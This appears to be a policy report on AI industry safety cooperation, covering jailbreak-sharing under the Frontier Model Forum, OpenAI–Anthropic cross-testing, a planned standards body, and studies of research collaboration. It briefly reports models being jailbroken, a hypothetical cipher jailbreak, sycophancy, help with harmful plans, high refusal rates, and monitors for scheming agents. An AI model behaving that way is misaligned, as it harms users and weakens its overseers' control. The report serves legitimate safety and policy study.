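In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as the methods of someone trying to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help make a biological weapon. Before the agreement, the Forum had mostly alerted researchers at other companies to findings that a member was publishing anyway.

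Suppose one company finds that its model will explain how to break into a power station when asked in a rare cipher. It can send the exact prompts to the other five companies, which test them on their own models and fix any model that answers. If every company shares one such jailbreak, each could learn of five others.

The agreement also allows members to use the information only for purposes such as evaluations, safeguards and safety research, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, a member may turn a rival's jailbreak into training data to close a known gap, but not to improve its product in general. This partly addresses the worry that safety methods also have commercial value, though a company could hardly check what its rivals' engineers did with an idea once they had read it.

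A body of hundreds could not safely exchange the same material. If each member had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a jailbreak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 per cent for six members and 95 per cent for 290. Members of the US consortium can give NIST proprietary information in confidence, but this doesn't share it with the other companies' engineers. The Forum's members send such information directly to the people who can repair a model.

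The agreement is voluntary, so a company could read everyone else's reports and send none of its own. In a group of six, though, the others would probably notice and could start sharing less themselves.

The evidence that the exchange works comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and computer security prompts that could have harmless or harmful uses. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example an outsider could check.

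Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. The Forum could still publish how many reports members sent each year, how many led to a fix, and how long the fixes took. Those numbers would show whether companies fixed anything sooner than they would have without the Forum.

Its members also plan to admit other frontier developers to the exchange and to explore sharing information with governments. The Forum argues, however, that companies would limit what they shared if a report to the Forum could trigger a legal duty to report to a regulator. This is plausible, but the argument also suits companies that would prefer regulators to know less.

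### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Two companies can cooperate more closely than six, and they don't need a consortium to do it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that direct relationships allow binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise. As an example of laboratories testing each other's models, he cites a pilot that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in the summer of 2025.

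Each company ran its internal safety tests on models the other had released, and both published their results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors. The Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

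Anthropic tested o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with harmful plans and undermining human oversight. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help simulated users do harm, and judged o3 at least as well aligned as its own models in most respects. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's, was sycophantic to some degree.

The exercise required each company to give the other fairly little access. Both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests could run, but neither handed over the model itself, and the models were already on the market. Each company did give up control over how its products' failures were reported, since a competitor published them.

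A developer tends to train its models against its own tests, so a rival's tests can expose faults that those would miss. The pilot gave both companies such tests without months of negotiation over common rules. But neither company had to repeat it, and a university or smaller developer could not have demanded the same access.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders have also paid for outside research. In October 2023, they and several philanthropic donors created the AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The Alignment Project later raised more than three times as much. The fund's main purpose was to develop new ways of evaluating and red-teaming models.

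In 2024, the fund gave its first grants to researchers it had approached. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains that they could study only model versions that companies had already deployed. They did not get the kind of access to unreleased models that government testers had obtained, so they could find a model's faults only after its release, too late to delay it.

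The second group of grantees came from open calls in late 2024. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 of them, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Together they had received over $5 million by December 2025, an average of about $450,000 each. Apollo Research is building monitors that try to detect from an AI agent's visible behaviour whether it is scheming against its users. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and the California Institute of Technology is working on detecting proteins that imitate dangerous ones.

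Apollo Research, FAR AI and SecureBio already specialised in such problems, so they might have found other money for similar work. The case that the fund started new work is probably stronger for Morgan State, because recruiting people for a controlled comparison is expensive and no single AI company gets much of the benefit.

The Meridian Institute, which managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research (Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*). It does not appear to have published an assessment of what the grants achieved, or any commitment to refill the fund. The takeover made the fund less independent, since an organisation that the companies govern now manages grants for research on their models.

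### A standards body modelled on FINRA

The Forum's members share information and advice, but each decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. He wrote that it would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to hire leading technical staff and pay for large-scale tests (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

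The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing a joint body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on one. On 24 September The Information reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

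The planned standards body would reportedly do much more than the Forum. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would decide how developers should test models before release, how they should report safety incidents, and what outside auditors must do to become certified. *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026) adds that it would turn the three companies' public safety promises into practical benchmarks. For example, if a company has promised not to release a model that gives someone "significant" help making a weapon, the body could define how much help is significant and how to measure it.

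The companies have also considered having the body test models itself. CAISI already does this for the government, but people in the industry doubt that it has enough money and technical expertise. A well-funded private tester could fill that gap, though it would depend on the companies whose models it tested.

The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look somewhat stronger than it is. Most American brokerages that deal with the public have to join FINRA by law, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI body would have no such supervisor, and its enforcement powers remain undefined. A developer that disliked a ruling might leave and keep selling its models.

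The Information reported that the three companies first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The industry-only plan may therefore be a second choice rather than an attempt to keep the government out.

None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December 2026, but the body was not yet late, since The Information had given early 2027 as a possible date. OpenAI had confirmed only that work was under way. The reported name, timetable and functions come from anonymous sources, so the body is best regarded as a plan.

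### The charge of a cartel

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but took issue with "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

Rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. A $5 million test costs a developer with $10 billion in revenue 0.05 per cent of that revenue, but costs one with $100 million 5 per cent. The three companies could also choose tests that their own models already pass. Cohere joined the US consortium at its launch and could at least argue there for cheaper methods, but it appears to have no role in the planned body.

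Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, have criticised self-regulation more generally. A company that helps to write a standard has reason to prefer one that won't delay its next product. Publishing the standards and inviting comments, as the Forum did with its jailbreak ratings, would expose the most obvious cases of self-interest, but outsiders would still have no vote on the standards.

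Joint work on safety can also raise antitrust problems, and how serious they are depends on what the companies agree to do. Felstead considers four such problems: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. Exchanging jailbreaks does little to raise prices. An agreement to pause development when models reach a dangerous threshold is much harder to defend, because it keeps products off the market, as an ordinary cartel does. Even a warning about a dangerous new capability may reveal to competitors how advanced a company's next model is.

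Companies may avoid useful cooperation because they fear an antitrust case, even one they would win. Felstead reports that Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. From 2000 until that year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had held in joint guidelines that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that consumers can benefit. Felstead wants new guidance or legislation to protect specified kinds of safety work, building on existing laws for joint research and information sharing.

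In response, the Forum points to a narrow agreement with legal safeguards that it says ensure antitrust compliance. This is a reasonable defence of sharing information about vulnerabilities, but it doesn't settle whether three companies may set conditions for releasing models across a whole industry. OpenAI has also asked the US government to establish formal safety standards and a regulator. A public regulator would weaken the cartel charge, because the companies would no longer have the final say. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies were still calling for tighter rules at the end of November.

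### The White House accord

The US government has so far preferred a voluntary arrangement. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House on controlling the risks of their models. President Trump, who has called fears about AI "a hoax", insisted that the industry could police itself, according to The National's *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (2026). Clayton, who Trump says will lead the task force, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, so he knows that arrangement well.

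The accord, the Forum and the planned standards body have overlapping but different memberships.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum (May 2026) | Planned standards body | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
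| SpaceX | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Members of Trump's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies were also to announce by then how they would monitor their models and keep them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date.

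These are mostly promises about what each company will do internally. Meetings about them could help the companies compare their controls, but the milestones don't require joint experiments or the exchange of test results. Two companies could meet the January deadline with quite different minimum standards.

The planned standards body could make the audits more comparable by certifying the auditors and giving them common tests. But the companies have to hire their auditors before the end of 2026, and the body may not exist until 2027. So the first auditors will probably start work without its certification.

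### Who is outside the room

Three developers that agree to run the same test before each release can easily see whether one of them skips it, and they may trust each other enough to share unpublished results. But the agreement does not bind a fourth developer, which may win customers by releasing its models sooner. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. Jensen Huang of Nvidia likewise describes safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve. Including such companies would make the group's rules matter more, but the group might have to weaken the rules until every member could accept them.

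Small groups also exclude people who have no product to defend. Six companies that train similar models may share a blind spot that an independent researcher can point out. Safety groups such as METR and Apollo Research would be useful for this reason, but they don't qualify for membership in the Forum because they don't train frontier models.

The companies could bring in a few such researchers without opening the exchange to hundreds of organisations. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, and OpenAI promised something similar. An evaluator who worked inside several companies could notice that two of them had the same unreported problem. The evaluators' independence would depend on who chose them, who paid them, and whether they could publish findings that a company disliked.

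## Measured effects of group size, meetings and money on researchers

Six companies can compare notes in a way that 290 organisations can't, partly because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of members. A group of n members contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so SEMATECH's 14 founders made up 91 pairs, while the 290 members of the US AI consortium made up 41,905. If each of those 41,905 pairs held one half-hour call a year, the calls would take 5,238 eight-hour working days, counting the time of both participants. That is about 50% more time than the members would contribute if each lent one employee for a day a month.

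Working groups cut the number because members only need to keep up with their own group.

| Arrangement of 290 members | Pairs within groups | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 41,905 | 100% |
| Five groups of 58 | 8,265 | 20% |
| 36 groups of eight or nine | 1,024 | 2% |

If each of the 36 small groups also sent a coordinator to a common meeting, the coordinators would add 630 pairs, for a total of 1,654. But two members in different groups may build the same test without ever finding out. If members were assigned to five groups at random, only about a fifth of the pairs building the same test would share a group. Small groups therefore prevent duplication only if the consortium sorts its members by topic.

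Most of those 41,905 conversations would be pointless, so the pair count overstates how much a group needs to talk. Researchers have compared the results of many projects to learn whether larger groups do worse in practice.

### Projects spread over several universities

Cummings and Kiesler (2005) studied 62 collaborations that the US National Science Foundation had supported in 1998 and 1999. According to the abstract, which appears in NESCent's reading list *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, projects whose leaders came from many disciplines reported as many good outcomes as projects with fewer disciplines. Projects whose leaders came from many universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes.

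This suggests that differences between institutions, and the distance between them, cause more trouble than differences in expertise. In his slides *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (2010), Cummings lists earlier findings that people who work far apart have fewer informal conversations, share fewer assumptions and know less about what their colleagues are doing. They also have more delays and misunderstandings, and local business distracts them more often.

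Bringing distant researchers together in person reduced the loss in the 62 projects, but only slightly. In *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) then studied 491 projects funded by the same agency. Dividing responsibility for tasks among the investigators and passing knowledge between them stood out as predictors of good outcomes, which included new knowledge, new tools and trained students. For example, in a test of whether a model can assist a cyberattack, one laboratory might write the questions, another run them on several models and a third check the scoring, with regular calls in which each explains its work to the others.

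Neither study was an experiment. Good project leaders may divide tasks clearly and also get good results for other reasons, and projects that need several universities may be harder from the start. In the smaller study, the researchers also reported their own outcomes. Video calls and shared documents have improved a lot since 1998, so distance may hinder projects less now.

These projects also had grants, named leaders and a common goal. In the US AI consortium, members pay for their own work, so a laboratory that falls behind on its part of a joint test loses no funding. Coordination is probably harder under those conditions, at least for members that attempt joint work.

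### Do large teams do less original work?

Wu, Wang and Evans argued in 2019 that larger teams usually don't produce more original research. They analysed the citation patterns of 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software, according to the summary in *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019). Teams of three or fewer were more likely to "disrupt" a field by introducing new ideas, while large teams were more likely to develop existing ones. Small teams also tended to build on older and less popular work. They considered both kinds of research necessary and wanted science policy to support teams of different sizes.

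Their conclusion rests on the disruption index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it drew on or together with that work. The formula is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. Suppose these numbers are 50, 20 and 30. The index is then (50 − 20) / 100, or 0.3. A score near 1 means that the paper has largely displaced its predecessors, and a score near −1 means that people nearly always cite it alongside them.

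Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the index penalises long reference lists. If a paper has 50 references, a later paper that cites it will probably also cite at least one of them, which moves that citation from F to B. A longer list also means that more papers cite the references but not the paper itself, which increases R and pushes the score towards zero. Larger teams cite more references, so they could get lower scores without doing less original work.

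To test this, Huang and Xie took papers published before 1990 and randomly deleted references from those by larger teams until papers of every team size had the same distribution of reference counts as single-author papers. When they recalculated the index, scores rose with team size instead of falling. The result was the same whether they counted citations over two years, 30 years or several periods in between.

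They also devised a measure that calculates the index separately for each of a paper's references and averages the results. On this measure, larger teams were more disruptive in all four major scientific domains and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. The measure also better distinguished papers that had won Nobel Prizes and other honours from ordinary ones. Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers from the same fields and decades.

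The same month, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) objected in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new measure makes almost everything important look disruptive. One of their examples is a 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter in which very cold atoms behave as one. Another team had already produced it in rubidium, and this paper extended the result to sodium. It scores −0.55 on the original index, as expected for work that builds on a recent discovery, but +0.61 on the new measure. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 have negative scores on the original index, and 106 of these become positive on the new one.

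This results from how the score is calculated. Suppose 1,000 later papers cite a discovery, and 100 of them also cite one of its references, which no other papers cite. The score for that reference is still (900 − 100) / 1,000, or 0.8. An obscure reference can't produce a negative score for a famous paper, and most reference lists contain many obscure references.

Lin and colleagues analysed 9.4 million journal articles. Among papers with the same number of references, those with several authors were more likely than single-author papers to be in the most developmental 5 per cent, and the difference was largest for teams of ten or more.

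Each side has found a real weakness in the other's method. Deleting references can hide a paper's most important predecessor, and Huang and Xie had to delete more of them from larger teams' papers. They acknowledge that the exercise doesn't identify cause and effect. The reply compares team sizes only at the developmental end of the scale, so large teams could also produce more of the most disruptive papers. The two groups also disagree about whether the original index falls as reference lists grow, perhaps because they studied different sets of papers. It is therefore unsafe to claim that either small or large teams are more original.

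### A consortium is not a team

Even a settled answer would be little help in deciding how many members a consortium should have. In these studies, a team is the people who wrote a paper together. The US consortium's 290 members have never written a paper together, and most have probably never worked together.

A consortium with many members can still work in small teams. In NIST's search evaluations, for example, each organisation built its own system. AILuminate was closer to one large team, because its contributors all worked on the same product. The research on team size is relevant to how many people a working group should assign to a task, and the research on universities is relevant to how many organisations those people should come from. Neither directly shows how many organisations a consortium should admit.

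A consortium's membership does determine who gets to meet whom, and researchers have tested the effect of that in an experiment.

### Ninety minutes in the same room

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* describes an experiment that Boudreau, Brady and colleagues ran at Harvard Medical School in early 2012, as part of a competition for grants of $50,000 to improve medical imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events and apply in teams of at least two. The 402 participants came from Harvard and its hospitals, and included imaging specialists and doctors with medical problems to solve.

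Each evening the organisers divided participants at random among four rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 90 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet of all the participants' posters and contact details. The only planned difference between pairs in the same room and pairs in different rooms was the chance to talk during the session, so the organisers could attribute a difference in later collaboration to it.

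Nineteen pairs of researchers who had been in the same room later applied for a grant together. About 11 would have done so anyway, judging by pairs who attended on the same evening but in different rooms. Being in the same room raised the probability that a pair applied together from 0.16 to 0.28 per cent, an increase of 75 per cent. The effect of this hour and a half together was about a third of the effect of working in the same hospital.

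The estimate is imprecise because it depends on about eight additional pairs. In the simplest analysis it is statistically significant at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 per cent. People whose posters stood next to each other were not significantly more likely to apply together, which is a little surprising if conversation produced the extra pairs. Two-thirds of the 224 applications included only one person who had attended, so most applicants found their partners elsewhere.

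Boudreau and his colleagues regard the setting as a best case because participants worked for related institutions in one city and had a grant to apply for within weeks. Participants still had trouble finding partners, so the problem may be worse elsewhere.

Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé found that cheaper travel led to more collaboration among chemists in different places. Strong scientists in weaker local environments benefited most, according to the abstract quoted in *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The chemists also took on more novel projects and more projects that combined skills from different subfields. A national consortium could similarly help a good safety researcher at a university where nobody else works on the subject.

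### What came of the meetings

In *Engineering serendipity* (2020), Lane, Ganguli and colleagues tracked the Harvard participants' publications from 2013 to 2018. They focused on 306 participants whose electronic badges recorded when two of them faced each other at close range. Among them were 15,817 pairs who had attended on the same evening.

On average, pairs from the same room published no more papers together than pairs from different rooms. The effect seemed to depend on how similar their work was:

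- **Partly overlapping fields.** Pairs who talked wrote about 1.2 more papers together over six years, but the margin of error runs from 0.2 fewer to 2.6 more. Only about 300 pairs were of this kind.
- **The same field.** Pairs who talked wrote about one paper fewer together, and cited each other's work about three times less.
- **Different fields.** Talking made no clear difference.

Lane and colleagues suggest that meeting helped people find partners with complementary skills, while people in the same field saw each other as competitors. This could matter to a consortium of AI developers, which share a field and also compete for customers. But the size of these effects is doubtful. For pairs in the same field who talked, the statistical model predicts minus 2.2 citations, which is impossible. The researchers also tested several outcomes and kinds of similarity, so some apparent effects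 may be due to chance.

The same-field result also differs from the pattern in the first months after the meetings, when joint applications increased most among people in the same clinical area. A consortium that counted new partnerships soon after an event could misjudge which ones would last.

There was some evidence that the meetings influenced what people studied. Lane and colleagues checked, for each pair of researchers, which subject keywords from one's earlier papers appeared in the other's later papers. Among pairs whose interests overlapped moderately, those who talked had picked up 7.7 per cent of their later keywords from each other, compared with 4.1 per cent for those who didn't. The difference was about six keywords per person, roughly as many as librarians attach to a single paper. This change in direction is small, but it is the kind a consortium would hope to cause. Random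 assignment makes the result more credible than a comparison of members and non-members would be.

### The price of a new topic

Meetings cost little, but they leave researchers free to keep working on the same topics. Grants give them a stronger reason to switch. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how much money it takes to get scientists to switch, using calls for proposals in which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, set aside money for a particular topic. Myers compared the topic of each call with the previous work of scientists who could apply.

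Scientists mostly applied for NIH money to do what they were already doing. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that similarity between a scientist's work and a funding call had about 100 times as much effect on the 1 per cent of scientists whose work was closest to the call as on those at the 80th percentile. Scientists were also more likely to apply when NIH offered more money, but money mattered much less than similarity.

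In a 2018 draft, Myers estimated that a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to make a scientist change direction by one standard deviation, which Myers described as a small change in substance. The draft's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

Suppose topics receive a similarity score for each scientist, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a virologist is considering two calls for proposals that score 70 and 60 for her. If four times the funding comes to an extra $1 million a year, the starting amount is about $333,000. She would therefore be as likely to apply for $1.33 million a year on the less familiar topic as for $333,000 a year on the familiar one. If the same ratio applied to a topic that scored 50, a funder would have to offer about $5.3 million a year, though the estimate may not hold that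 far from her field.

These dollar amounts come from the draft, but Myers also concluded in the published article that even a small change takes a substantial amount of money. He didn't conclude that funders should stop choosing topics. The scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

The price of getting researchers to change topics could be quite different for AI safety. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, animals and staff, while a machine-learning researcher can often use the same computers and much of the same code. Moving from general model testing to safety testing may be a smaller change than one standard deviation, and moving from economics to AI alignment may be a much larger one.

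A funder also doesn't need to persuade the typical scientist to change fields. The Alignment Project attracted economists and physicists with much smaller grants than Myers's estimate would suggest. Its organisers needed only 60 good proposals from anywhere in the world, so they could rely on the people who were already most willing to switch.

### Two groups that rarely discuss each other's work

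Some researchers who could contribute to AI safety already work on neighbouring problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics, published up to July 2025. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harm that AI already causes, and the safety papers more with risks from AI's growing capabilities. But concerns about transparency, the difficulty of reproducing results and weak governance appeared in both.

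Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model rate how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as "disengaged" and only 59 papers as serious attempts to connect the two fields. The 95.4 per cent figure probably exaggerates the hostility between the fields, because a paper about one narrow technical problem has little reason to discuss a neighbouring field. It still suggests that many people with partly overlapping interests don't use each other's work.

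A broad consortium is well placed to introduce people who might otherwise never meet. The US consortium's members, for example, include civil rights groups and specialists in dangerous model capabilities. The Harvard results offer some hope that such introductions would be useful, since the pairs that seemed to benefit were those with partly overlapping fields.

The collection is less suitable for estimating how much safety research companies, universities and governments each do. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers. A different choice of laboratories could have changed each sector's share considerably. Companies also keep some of their safety work private, so no collection of papers would include it.

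### What to expect from a large consortium without grants

These findings suggest that a body like the US consortium, which charges a small fee and pays no grants, would cause few researchers to change direction. The US consortium's annual fee income is less than a third of the extra money that Myers estimated it would take to get one NIH scientist to change topic slightly. Members would mostly join the working groups closest to their existing work.

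The consortium's meetings might start some collaborations. If each of the 290 members sent one researcher, and each of the five working groups held one session that worked as well as the Harvard evenings, the meetings would lead about 10 of the 8,265 pairs within the groups to collaborate, in addition to about 13 that would have done so anyway. That would be a good result for five meetings. The true number would probably be lower, because the Harvard researchers met in smaller rooms and had grants to apply for soon afterwards. Members who then tried to run joint projects across many organisations would need to divide the tasks clearly, which the consortium's rules don't require.

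The prediction could fail because many of the US consortium's members are companies, which can tell their employees what to work on, whereas Myers studied scientists who choose their own topics. If a manager decided after a meeting that the company should test its chatbot for leaks of private data, a team could start the next week without a grant.

Safety researchers may also lack other things more than money. A good dataset could draw them to a new topic, as NIST's collections drew search researchers. The Harvard evenings would be a poor guide to a dataset's value, because their organisers introduced people to each other but gave them no data.

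These studies also didn't measure how much duplicate work researchers dropped, so a consortium could save its members effort in a way the results don't predict.

NIST could find out at little cost how its meetings compare. At the next general meeting, it could randomly assign members to discussion rooms, as the Harvard organisers did. A year later, it could ask members whom they had worked with and what they had started or stopped doing since the meeting.
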